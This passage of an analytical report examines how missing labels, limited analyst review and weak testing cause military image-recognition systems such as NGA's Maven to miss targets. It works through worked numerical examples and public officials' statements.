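A labeller who overlooks an object teaches the network to treat it as background, as happened with the early drone footage. An analyst's review can have the same effect. In the rail yard, the second tank scored below the threshold, so the analyst was shown only the first and confirmed it. If NGA then trains a network on the tile without anyone searching it again, the second tank becomes an example of empty ground.

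Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty. With a common formula, the penalty for a score *q* is

−ln(*q*) if the label is "tank"

−ln(1 − *q*) if the label is "background"

The second tank's score of 0.41 therefore brings a penalty of 0.53, which the network can reduce by scoring such tanks lower. A score of 0.9 would have brought a penalty of 2.3. Training therefore pushes the network hardest to lower its scores for the unlabelled tanks it recognises best.

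One bad example among thousands does little harm. The trouble comes when labels are missing from the same kind of object again and again. Suppose that a share *p* of the patches with a certain appearance really are tanks, and that people label a share *c* of those tanks. A network with enough training data and capacity will learn to score such patches at about

*s* = *c* × *p*

This is a simplification, since developers often weight some examples more heavily than others. The table uses invented numbers to show how it applies to tanks in the open and tanks under camouflage nets. People label the first training set without a detector. Analysts produce the second set by reviewing only the detections that score at least 0.5, and they add a few other tanks they find by eye.

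| | Tank in the open | Tank under a net |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such patches that are tanks | 95% | 80% |
| Share of these tanks labelled in the first set | 95% | 60% |
| Score after first training | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Share of these tanks labelled in the second set | 95% | 20% |
| Score after training on the second set | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The netted tanks at first score just below the threshold, so analysts see no boxes on them and label few of them. The next network then scores them much lower. Reducing the threshold to 0.4 would have revealed them after the first training but not after the second. If analysts later stop searching by eye, the score will fall further.

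Developers can slow the decline by keeping the old labels. If half the training examples came from each set, people would have labelled 40% of the netted tanks overall, and the score would be 0.32 instead of 0.16, but still too low for a box to appear on the screen.

Missing labels do less harm when they are missing at random. If tired labellers overlooked 30% of tanks regardless of appearance, every tank's score would fall by 30%. Tanks would still score higher than sheds, and a lower threshold would restore the detections. In the review workflow, though, the missing labels tend to be those of the tanks that are hardest to see, because both the detector and the analyst are more likely to miss them.

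The Open Images audit described earlier shows how large such gaps in the labels can be, but NGA has published no comparable audit for its own models.

The same gaps can make a better detector look worse. Suppose test images contain 100 vehicles, and people have labelled 70 of them. An old detector finds 65 of the labelled vehicles and none of the others. A new one finds the same 65 and 20 of the unlabelled vehicles. Each also marks ten spots where there is no vehicle.

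| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision according to the labels | 87% | 68% |
| True precision | 87% | 89% |
| Recall according to the labels | 93% | 93% |
| True recall | 65% | 85% |

The new detector finds 20 more vehicles than the old one, but the test counts each one as a false alarm, so a developer who trusted the labels would keep the old detector.

### Corrections for missing labels

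Machine-learning researchers call the general problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. The most reliable correction is to have people search some images completely, without the detector's boxes, and use only those images to train the network to recognise empty ground. This takes a lot of work, but the labels can be used for both training and testing.

A method that takes less work is to leave doubtful patches out of the training penalty. For example, the software might ignore any unlabelled patch that the current network scores above 0.2. The second tank would then no longer count as background. But many of the ignored patches will be sheds and shadows, which the network needs to learn to reject. Analysts' explicit rejections help because a person has looked at each of those spots and decided there is no tank. Developers should therefore treat a rejected box very differently from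 a patch nobody has commented on.

The software can also give unlabelled patches less weight instead of ignoring them. The network is then penalised less for detecting tanks that nobody labelled, but it also learns less from empty ground, so it may produce more false alarms.

If developers know how often people label a kind of object, they can correct its score by division:

*p* = *s* / *c*

For the netted tanks, dividing 0.16 by 0.2 gives the true share, 80%. But the developers need to know that people label only 20% of those tanks, which takes an audit of the kind described earlier. If they used the average labeling rate for all tanks, scores for the netted ones would still be too low.

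Another approach uses a different network, preferably one trained on other data or data from another sensor, to propose boxes for people to check. It can recover many missed objects, but if nobody checks the proposals, the network's mistakes enter the next training set.

NGA says on its page that it is exploring synthetic learning and labelling. Artificial images have no missing labels, but the objects in them, like planted test targets, may not look quite real.

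These methods are also relevant to newer kinds of model. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA was starting to train leading industry models on its past reports. An analyst who overlooks a launcher in an image can't include it in a report based on that image. But a report that draws on intercepted signals or other intelligence might mention it, and someone could then return to the image and add the missing label.

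### What accreditation covers

NGA vets models through a scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Whitworth announced the pilot on 30 August 2024, and NGA (2024) explained a few days later that accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven and one developed by an intelligence partner. It had also set criteria for its model card, a document that typically summarises what a model is for, what data went into it and how it performed.

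According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, NGA opened the process more widely in 2026 by inviting companies to have their computer-vision models validated in 90 days, and those that succeed may gain an advantage in bidding for contracts.

Good test procedures matter, but a carefully tested model could still miss 40% of vehicles. Whether it passes an assessment depends on the required recall, and NGA's announcement sets no minimum. An assessor should also ask whether the people who labeled the test data had seen another model's bounding boxes.

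Whitworth explained the scheme mainly in terms of wrong identifications. He told DefenseScoop that positive identification determines whether the United States might later have to apologise. Federal News Network (2024) quotes him as saying the aim was to ensure that anyone who touches NGA's code understands "that we're staying principled". These are good reasons to worry about false alarms, but failing to detect a launcher can also cause deaths.

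His May 2024 keynote, which NGA published, has the same emphasis. He said that the agency was building measures against cognitive biases, "such as confirmation biases induced by false positive detections". For example, an analyst might see a box around a shed and persuade herself that it's a tank. He didn't mention the opposite error, in which she assumes the ground is empty because there is no box.

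The keynote describes automated measures of user behaviour that could help to detect that error. Whitworth said that Maven builds them into the system to check that people act consistently with American laws and principles. If they include which parts of an image an analyst viewed and for how long, NGA could find out how much she searches outside the boxes. Whitworth didn't specify what the software records.

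NGA also trains developers and users to assess the risks of AI, and asks them to sign a pledge to use it responsibly. The pledge may make analysts more careful, but it gives them no information about how often their detectors miss a launcher.

### What NGA has measured

NGA has published quite a few figures about its computer vision. The table's May 2024 and May 2025 entries come from Whitworth's keynotes in those years.

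| Date | Figure or claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Millions of data labels | Amount of training material |
| May 2024 | Accuracy "to meet or exceed" human performance | Unclear, since it has no number |
| May 2025 | Millions of detections a day | Marks on images, whether true or false |
| May 2025 | 20,000 active users | People using NGA Maven through more than 35 tools |
| May 2025 | 80% improvement in latency | How long models take to process data |
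| May 2025 | Nearly eightfold rise in key publication rates over three years | Output of intelligence products |
| May 2025 | Targeting time cut from hours to minutes | One unit's speed in one exercise |
| May 2025 | 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | Staff needed for targeting |

Whitworth said that the number of users had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and more than doubled since January 2025, which puts it below 5,000 at the first date and below 10,000 at the second. More users may notice more errors, but they may also all rely on output with the same missed detections.

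Whitworth linked the eightfold rise in publications to new and compelling events around the world and didn't credit AI with it. His comparison of the two targeting cells appears to be the one Probasco had already published, though he added that the smaller team had outperformed the older one.

Whitworth stressed latency most. He told The Cipher Brief that "we all want a report card", and that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models ran. An 80% improvement would cut a ten-minute wait to two minutes, which could decide whether a launcher is still there when a missile arrives. But latency doesn't show whether the detector found the launcher, and using a smaller network or coarser images can reduce latency at the expense of recall. Whitworth didn't give the original time or the recall before and after the change.

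The accuracy claim is the most relevant to missed targets because it covers detection as well as classification and tracking. The 2024 keynote includes it in a list of ways NGA Maven was "already aiding" military commands. NGA's page has a similar list but refers to "improving" the models to meet or exceed human performance, so it is unclear whether they had already reached that level. The claim also needs a human baseline, because an analyst searching for tanks in clear desert images will find a much larger share than one searching images of a snowy forest at the end of a shift.

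None of these figures is a recall or miss rate, and neither rate appears in the two keynotes, the Cipher Brief interview, NGA's page on GEOINT AI, its announcement of the accreditation pilot or Bredenkamp's April 2026 testimony. Classified documents may well contain such rates, and Bredenkamp told the subcommittee that she would also answer questions in a closed session.

News reports of other speeches from 2026 contain none either. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) reports that in May Bredenkamp described a forthcoming AI framework that would cover everything from analysis to governance. Baker's account in June focused on how data moves through the agency. ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reports that Michelle Aten, NGA's chief AI officer, has described a task force that assesses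 the return on investment of AI tools. To calculate that return for a detector, the task force would have to assign some value to the targets the detector misses.

Outside scrutiny has dealt mostly with how Maven is managed. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises an evaluation of Maven that NGA's and the Pentagon's inspectors general issued that February. They concluded that NGA had made significant progress in bringing Maven into its operations but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising its current and future AI capabilities. They recommended a documented process with milestones, a plan for sustaining the technology and a way to handle user requests. The summary does not include a test of how many targets the models found.

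NGA does publish an error figure for less sensitive work. Whitworth said in 2025 that software for processing maritime safety messages had reduced data-entry errors by 35%. Staff can find such errors by checking entries against the original messages, and the figure is of little use to an adversary. A detector's recall is harder to measure, and knowing it could help an adversary decide how to hide its launchers. That is a good reason to keep detailed rates secret, but NGA could still disclose whether and how often it measures recall through blind audits without revealing which targets its models miss.

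## Intelligence products released without an analyst's review

NGA tells its readers when no analyst has worked on a product. In early June 2025 Whitworth, then its director, told a technology conference that the agency had adopted a template that surrounds such products and bears the words "machine-generated GEOINT". According to Breaking Defense, he said that "no human hands" take part and suggested that these products were already circulating at the highest levels of government. He wanted combatant commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know that they were looking at something "100 percent machine-generated". He also suggested that no other member of the US intelligence community routinely applied such a label.

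The label includes a matrix that shows whether software carried out "the exploitation of the image itself" (intelligence jargon for reading the image) or the dissemination (sending the product to its readers). That allows at least four combinations, shown here with invented examples.

| Who read the image | Who sent the product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Person | An analyst writes a report and emails it to a command |
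| Analyst | Software | An analyst confirms a tank, and software sends the record to subscribers |
| Software | Person | A duty officer forwards a list of detections |
| Software | Software | A detection goes straight to a commander's map |

Only the last product has had no human involvement. The duty officer might check every box on the list, or none, before forwarding it. NGA's ordinary reviewed workflow doesn't fit neatly into any row, although the real matrix may have more levels than this one.

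Software also fills in the label. It uses information included with the product, an NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense. If that information comes from activity logs, the software can record that an analyst opened the image and clicked "accept", but not how carefully the analyst examined it.

The spokesperson would not release a picture of the template or the full text of the disclosures. NGA has not published which kinds of product it releases without review, how many it releases or how often they are wrong. The label could be on a daily count of ships in a harbour, where being off by one hardly matters, or on the coordinates of a missile launcher.

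### The June 2026 date

Michael Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, published in Politico Magazine in September 2025, is the source of a widely repeated claim by Whitworth that Maven would begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Maven would use language models to do this, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton was responsible for adding them.

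Whitworth had used the quoted phrase three months earlier to describe products that were already circulating. In Breaking Defense's account of that speech, he gave no 2026 date and did not mention language models. He may have announced a second, more ambitious step during the summer. Or the magazine may have mistaken an existing practice for a plan, in which case commanders were receiving unreviewed products a year before the supposed start.

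By late 2026 NGA had apparently neither confirmed that the language-model products existed nor announced that it had dropped them. In a May speech, Bredenkamp called her forthcoming AI framework a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). She also talked about equipping every employee for "human machine teaming". According to NGA's *Industry Release*, a notice to contractors, a call for technology planned for fiscal year 2027 is meant to speed the move to "autonomous, predictive, data-centric GEOINT", partly through human-machine teaming. When NGA announced that it was preparing to use generative AI, it wrote that human oversight "remains essential". These statements are consistent with a plan to review every product or only one in a hundred.

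Some of the components needed to release intelligence products without an analyst's review exist. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated in a June 2026 court declaration that Maven used a government version of xAI's language model, Grok, to support targeting and intelligence. CSIS describes a tool in Maven Smart System that tracks the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners and automatically sends releasable products to their networks. But the Pentagon's AI office runs Maven Smart System, so neither example shows what NGA sends out under its own label.

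Language models could make missed targets harder to notice. In the rail yard described earlier, the list of detections has no entry for the second tank. A language model that turns the list into prose might write, "One tank was present on the northern siding, and no other armour was observed." A commander would reasonably conclude from this that someone had searched the rest of the yard. Developers could prevent the software from writing such sentences unless it also had a record of the area searched and the detector's tested recall.

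### Speed and volume

One argument for releasing products without review is the amount of imagery to search. In a 2024 interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth said that NGA looks for objects that fill about two hundred-thousandths of a percent of the field of view, a figure he had deliberately blurred. Taken at face value, that is equivalent to a vehicle covering 240 pixels in an image of 1.2 billion pixels, or about 1,000 screenfuls. An analyst who spent half a minute on each screenful would need more than eight hours for one image.

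Review can also take longer than production. Whitworth said in his May 2025 keynote that automated tools had helped NGA produce 7,500 maps of Latin America in a little over seven and a half weeks. Each map took 20 minutes to make, compared with about two months under the old process. Spending an hour checking each map would have required about 25 people working full-time for the whole period. Whitworth didn't say whether anyone checked the maps or whether they carried the label.

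More work of this kind is coming. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NGA Seeks AI-Driven Solutions for Automated Global Change Detection* that NGA wants software to find meaningful changes in imagery worldwide, with less manual analysis. Demand can also rise faster than an agency can train people. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven Smart System rose 89% from one month to the next during the 2026 war against Iran.

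For mobile targets, the delay from an analyst's review causes misses. Suppose launchers stay in one place for 90 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. If review delays each report by an hour, about half of the launchers will have left before the report arrives. Even a review that finds 78.5% of the launchers would then give commanders the current position of only about 40%. A detector that found 70% and reported at once would do much better, despite its false alarms.

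This argument is strongest when acting on a false alarm does little harm. If an unreviewed detection only prompts a satellite to take another picture, a mistake wastes one picture. NGA could release such products immediately and have an analyst correct them afterwards. A correction helps much less if a commander has already fired on a false detection.

### What readers lose without a reviewer

Without an analyst's review, no one filters out false alarms. The effect on missed targets depends on what the analysts were doing before. The table uses the earlier images with 1,000 vehicles. In the last column, the analyst also finds 40% of the vehicles the detector did not mark and adds no false detections.

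| | No review | Analyst checks only the boxes | Analyst also searches the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the product | 1,000 | 695 | 815 |
| False entries | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Vehicles missing | 300 | 335 | 215 |
| Precision | 70% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Final recall | 70% | 66.5% | 78.5% |

If an agency's analysts check only the boxes the model has drawn, dropping their review sends readers ten times as many false entries, but the reports miss slightly fewer vehicles because no one wrongly rejects a correct detection. If the analysts also search the rest of the image, dropping their review makes the reports miss 85 more vehicles. The risk of missing targets therefore supports keeping reviewers only if they look beyond the boxes.

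An agency could also limit false alarms without reviewers by releasing only detections with very high scores. Suppose 400 of the boxes score above 0.9 and 392 of those mark real vehicles. Precision would be 98%, higher than on either reviewed list, but the product would omit 608 of the 1,000 vehicles. Readers would find nearly every entry correct and might come to assume that areas without entries had no vehicles. NGA hasn't disclosed whether it sets a stricter threshold for products that no one reviews.

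Without reviewers, the agency also stops collecting analysts' rejections. It could replace them by having analysts check a random sample after release. Checking 200 entries from the unreviewed list would take just over half an hour at ten seconds each. This would let them estimate the list's precision to within about six percentage points, but not how many vehicles are missing from it.

Whitworth's answer to the loss of an analyst's review is to label the products as machine-generated. He said that readers who know this can assess a product and possibly ask additional questions. But if a commander asks whether an object is really a launcher, someone at NGA has to open the image and look. The review then happens after delivery, and only for products that prompt a question. A commander is more likely to question a surprising detection than a map that shows no detections.

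Readers may also trust unreviewed products too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes automation bias as excessive deference to automated systems, which can leave a person merely watching the machine decide instead of making the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, and lists Project Maven's computer vision among the systems governments should examine. Both papers discuss nuclear decisions and argue from general principles. Neither includes tests of readers of NGA's products, and experiments are needed to measure how much people defer to a machine's marks.

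Readers may also come to distrust unreviewed products. An article in War on the Rocks argues that operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. It adds that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. If unreviewed products range from excellent to poor but all carry the same wording, a reader who has been misled once may start to ignore the good ones.

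### Exceptions that cover most of the mission

Whitworth said a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. These exceptions to automatic release are NGA's core missions. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked him in 2024 to describe the agency's work, he said the three words to memorise were targeting, warning and safety, the last meaning safety of navigation.

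It isn't clear what NGA would still release fully automatically. Perhaps it limits automatic release to routine monitoring and cues for other sensors. Or perhaps the word "may" is important, and a model's output on a target can go to a commander unreviewed if its score is high enough. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* quotes Whitworth calling warning and positive identification a "no-fail mission", which would suggest a strict rule, but he has not publicly described one.

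Whitworth said the model should be "humble enough" to accept a human check. In software, this would probably mean a rule that sends some detections to an analyst, for example those with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. The analyst could then reject a shed that scored 0.6 as a tank, but would not be sent a real tank that scored 0.1. To catch missed targets, the rule would have to select imagery using something other than the detector's output, such as the importance of the site, the weather or a random draw.

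He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that he didn't know whether targeting would become autonomous. He thought autonomy was not the American way of war for offensive operations but probably was for defensive ones. An air-defence crew with seconds to react has a much stronger reason to skip an analyst's review than staff planning the next day's strikes.

### How the label compares with the standards for analysts

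A reader can learn from the label "machine-generated GEOINT" how NGA made a product, but not how often that type of product is wrong.

Human analysts have to be more specific. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires them to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements and describe the quality of their sources. It also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. On this scale, a randomly chosen entry on the unreviewed list of 1,000 is "likely" to be a real vehicle, while one on either reviewed list is "almost certain" to be. Commanders could use this information, but they cannot get it from the label.

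The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which reflects how well supported a judgement is. For a detection, a tested score could supply the likelihood, and confidence would depend on how closely the test conditions matched those of the current image. A more useful label might read, "In desert tests, eight in ten such detections were correct. We have not tested this model in snow."

Negative findings need their own figure, which depends on recall. Suppose analysts believe there is an even chance that a launcher is in a valley, and the detector marks 70% of launchers. If it marks nothing and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance that a launcher is there is

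(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 23%

In the directive's vocabulary, a launcher is then "unlikely" (20 to 45%). If an analyst also searches the valley and would spot 40% of unmarked launchers, the chance falls to 15%, or "very unlikely". Both are well above "almost no chance" (1 to 5%), which is how a busy reader might interpret an empty map.

NGA's products may contain some of this information inside the frame. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that positive identification means informing a commander of "my level of confidence" that a target is not a noncombatant, and that Maven gives levels of confidence to the person who authorises a strike. He didn't explain whether these levels come from tests or are the network's scores. NGA could also argue that a single detection is data and that the directive's rules apply only to analysis. That argument is fair for a box on an image,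 but much weaker for a paragraph that a language model has written for a commander.

A label on an intelligence product also needs to stay with the information when someone copies it. Defense One reports that all US combatant commands use Maven Smart System. If a staff officer at one of these commands copies a launcher's coordinates from a labelled product into a target list, the label is not copied with them unless the software attaches it to the record itself.

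### When a good machine erodes human skill

Analysts whom an agency keeps in reserve may lose the ability to take over. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker and human experts to look for errors. The checker sometimes stops working. Human skill fades without practice or training, and both cost money, so the organisation has to decide how much skill to maintain.

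They measure the ability to tell errors from harmless cases with a standard index, *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors found, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the model, the square of this index is the sum of three contributions:

*d′*² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker

Untrained people contribute a baseline of 0.25. With the best checker, the organisation keeps human skill of only 0.48, and the checker contributes 16. These add up to 16.73, so *d′* is 4.09, and the organisation finds 99.3% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the checker fails, the total drops to 0.73 and the organisation finds 21.5% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

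| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan state that these are simulated outcomes and not measured failure rates. None of them comes from imagery analysis.

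The organisation in the model foresees that skill will fade and bears the full consequences of every error it misses. It still cuts practice, because extra skill prevents few errors while a very good checker is working. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker still does better, missing 8.8% of errors compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, while the one with the weakest checker misses 23.0%.

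In NGA's case, the checker would be the detector, and the human skill would be finding targets by eye. Judging boxes all day gives an analyst practice in rejecting false alarms but little in searching. Releasing products without review would remove the practice in rejecting false alarms too. A cyberattack could interrupt the detector's work, as could an unfamiliar setting such as the snow in Ukraine that made Maven perform badly in 2022.

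The organisation in the model knows when its checker has failed, which is an important difference from NGA's situation. A detector that meets a new kind of camouflage draws fewer boxes, so NGA might not realise that it needed its reserve of skilled searchers. Gan and Gan suggest catching such failures by regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers. Their result also depends on the assumption that human skill and the checker can largely replace each other. If a better detector makes an expert's judgement more valuable, an agency could have good reason to keep more experts.

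The real-world evidence Gan and Gan cite is limited. In a colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. Gan and Gan caution that changes in effort or in the patients could also explain the drop.

Keeping a reserve of skill doesn't have to be very expensive. In the simulation, requiring people to always be able to find at least half of the errors unaided adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two. But the organisation has to start training before a failure occurs. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation has to begin with 37% more skill than it needs.

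US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An equivalent rule for NGA would keep analysts in practice by requiring each of them to search a minimum number of images every quarter without seeing the detector's boxes. If the agency picked those images at random and compared the analysts' finds with the hidden detections, the searches would also serve as a blind audit of the detector's misses.

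## Tests scored against known answers

A tester with an answer key can count missed targets directly. Officials have usually quoted Maven's figures without mentioning an answer key, as they did with the 60% and 80% from the 2017 ScanEagle trial. The closest thing to a public scored test is a comparison Bloomberg reported in February 2024, in which people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

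### People at 84%, Maven at 60%

"Correctly identified" could describe two different tests. Testers might give people and Maven images containing 100 tanks and count how many each finds. The percentages would then be recall, and people would have missed 16 tanks and Maven 40. Or the testers might point to an object and ask what it is. Because the testers would already have found the object, the percentages would measure only how often people and Maven name it correctly, not how many tanks they overlook.

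*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, refers to tests in which Maven "successfully identified objects", but doesn't mention tanks. It also doesn't specify whether the test images came from satellites or drones, how many objects they contained or how long the analysts had.

Small tests are unreliable. With only 25 tanks, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 65% to 94% for people and from 41% to 77% for Maven. With 400 tanks, the gap between them would be far too large to attribute to chance.

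The table shows what would happen to 100 tanks under different ways of working, assuming that the figures measure recall, that people and Maven searched the same images, and that the tanks Maven misses are no harder for people to find than other tanks.

| Way of working | Tanks found |
|---|---|
| Analysts search everything without Maven | 84 |
| Maven works alone | 60 |
| Analysts check only Maven's boxes and recognise 84% of the tanks in them | 50 |
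| Analysts accept every correct box and search the rest by eye | 94 |

A box draws attention to a tank, so analysts who check only the boxes would probably recognise more than 84% of the tanks in them. But even if they recognised every one, they would find only 60 tanks, 24 fewer than the 84 they would have found without the software. The 94 in the last row is probably too high, because a tank under trees is hard for both the software and the analysts to find.

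This comparison assumes that analysts have time to search every image. If tanks are evenly spread and analysts can search less than about 71% of the images, Maven alone finds more tanks. Bloomberg's figures are therefore consistent with both the case for using Maven and the case against looking only at its boxes.

The 84% also shows that trained people make many errors even without a machine to mislead them. People make errors on easier tasks too. In *Overhead MNIST* (2021), a person sorted small overhead images into classes such as helicopters and parking lots, without having to search for anything. The labeller agreed with the answer key on 93.86% of the images, but on only 50 of 60 helicopters. A standard neural network reached 96.4%. Some of the disagreements may have been errors in the key, since people made the key too.

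A fair comparison of people and software needs an answer key that doesn't depend on other people looking at the same images. An exercise with planted targets can provide one.

In Bloomberg's comparison, the machine did worse than humans by 24 percentage points, although Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Three months after Bloomberg's article, Whitworth repeated NGA's aim of models that "meet or exceed" human performance. Achieving that would have required closing the gap, unless he had a different model or measure in mind.

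### New ground and new weather

Maven's accuracy can fall below 30%, US officials told Bloomberg. *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a news account of Maven's growth, links this figure to desert terrain like western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. The article separately lists snow, which gave Maven so much trouble in Ukraine, with dense foliage and decoys as known hindrances. Airwars gives the same list and also links a drop in accuracy to western Iraq.

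A drop in performance in the desert is surprising because, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven's training data emphasised deserts. If the number is right, "desert" is too broad a term for the conditions in which a detector works. A network trained on vehicles on pale, dry sand may perform poorly after rain has darkened the ground or a storm has half-buried the vehicles.

Manson's book has a clearer example, which The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* repeats. The models had a success rate of 70% against the dry, yellowish earth of Afghanistan, but only 30% against dense jungle in the Philippines. A network learns which patterns of light and dark usually accompany a person. On bare ground, a person may appear as a dark upright shape with a clean edge and a shadow, but in front of jungle the edge blends into the leaves and the shadow is lost among other shadows.

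The review doesn't define "success rate". If it means recall, the models went from missing 30 people in every 100 to missing 70. But people watching the video would also have found the jungle harder, and there is no human score on the same footage to compare with either figure. So part of the drop may be due to the scene rather than a weakness specific to the software.

Jules Hurst writes in Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers 2025* (2025) that training images should have the same resolution, viewing angles and part of the spectrum as the images the detector will process in use. He cites a 2019 paper on a Google algorithm that easily recognised vehicles on a road but made startling errors when the vehicles were flipped over.

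Maven had a similar problem in Ukraine with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. If the answer key lists every tank, leaving one of these unmarked counts as a missed target. But a targeting officer does not want to fire at a wreck, and would consider it an error to mark one.

Testers can most easily isolate the effect of snow by adding it to pictures that a network has already handled. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) did this by adding falling snow to drone images of people.

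| Network | Accuracy without snowflakes | Accuracy with snowflakes |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler network (CNN) | 73.1% | 58.2% |
| Stronger network (ResNet) | 94.3% | 89.7% |

The stronger network did much better, but its error rate still rose from 5.7% to 10.3%. The greatest height from which the system detected a person fell from 27 to 24 metres. These results don't apply to satellites, which photograph the ground from hundreds of kilometres up and rarely get a clear optical picture while snow is falling. The problem for satellites is snow on the ground, which hides tracks, covers vehicles and turns a dark background white.

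Manson told Hendrix that spray on a drone boat's lens could sometimes make an algorithm lose the vessel it was tracking. She also said that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had seen video demonstrations of Maven algorithms identifying Chinese destroyers. She told Bateman that the algorithms could identify them "sometimes". A demonstration can show that a detector is able to recognise a destroyer, but measuring its miss rate requires counting all the destroyers in footage chosen without regard to how the detector performs on it.

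Choosing the best of many algorithms creates another problem, because some will score well by luck. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the military narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. Suppose that 1,500 detectors each really find half of all vehicles, and that testers score each one on 100 vehicles. The best 24 would average about 63% by luck alone. The testers would need to score these 24 again on new images to discover that they were no better than the rest. The review doesn't explain how the military made its choice, and many of the algorithms presumably looked for different things.

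### Ten false detections per square kilometre

*Point, click, destroy* also gives a false-alarm figure for Ukraine: even well into its use there, Maven made ten wrong marks per square kilometre searched. This false-alarm density is more useful than a percentage alone because it can be used to estimate analysts' workload. At that rate, a region 50 kilometres square would produce 25,000 false detections, and an analyst judging one every ten seconds would need about 69 hours to reject them.

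The same density of false marks can produce very different levels of precision. If a detector finds 60% of vehicles and makes ten false marks per square kilometre, its precision is 38% where there are ten vehicles per square kilometre, because it makes six correct marks for every ten false ones. Where there is one vehicle per square kilometre, its precision falls to about 6%. The same detector may therefore seem tolerable over a crowded front line but useless over the emptier land behind it, where analysts are most likely to be searching for a hidden launcher.

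Paul Lushenko's survey of senior officers at two US war colleges also appears in *The Autonomy Papers 2025*. He quotes one of them who wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. A detector that makes ten false detections per square kilometre would need 190 correct ones in the same area to reach 95% precision.

The density tells us nothing about missed targets. Engineers could reduce it to zero by switching the detector off.

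### A missile seen from above

Major General Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Military Times dates the case to 2021. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%.

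The 90% was therefore the program's own confidence, not its score on an earlier test. Simpson also didn't say whether 25% was the share of missiles the program found or the share of its marks that were correct. Military Times writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which suggests a battlefield failure, but Defense One describes a test.

A change of viewing angle matters because it changes which surfaces the sensor sees. Take an invented missile launcher that is 3 metres wide and 3.5 metres high, and suppose that a sensor views it from the side at an angle *e* above the horizon. The heights of its side and top in the picture are in proportion to

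side = 3.5 × cos *e*

top = 3 × sin *e*

The side of the launcher makes up about 67% of its visible area at 30 degrees but only 9% at 85 degrees, where the launcher looks like little more than a long rectangle. A network that has learned to recognize wheels, a cab door and the outline of a raised missile will find almost none of them at that angle. The sensor and the number of missiles also changed, so the angle may not explain the whole drop.

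The program's confidence stayed high because a network calculates its score from the features it finds, not from how familiar the picture is. Many networks add up the evidence for a class into a total *z* and convert it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a network has learned to start at −1.3 and add 1.5 for long straight edges, 1.2 for a pale cylinder and 0.8 for a narrow shadow beside it. A missile with all three features gets a total of 2.2, which converts to a score of 0.90. In the oblique training images, perhaps nine in ten objects with that score were missiles. Seen from above, a pipe on a lorry may have the same three features, and it will also score 0.90 because the formula has no term for an unfamiliar viewing angle.

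Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data, not the algorithm. Defense One explains that better data is hard to get because few people can photograph a Chinese or Russian missile system from every side, as carmakers can with pedestrians. The military may have many images from one viewpoint and very few from any other. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images.

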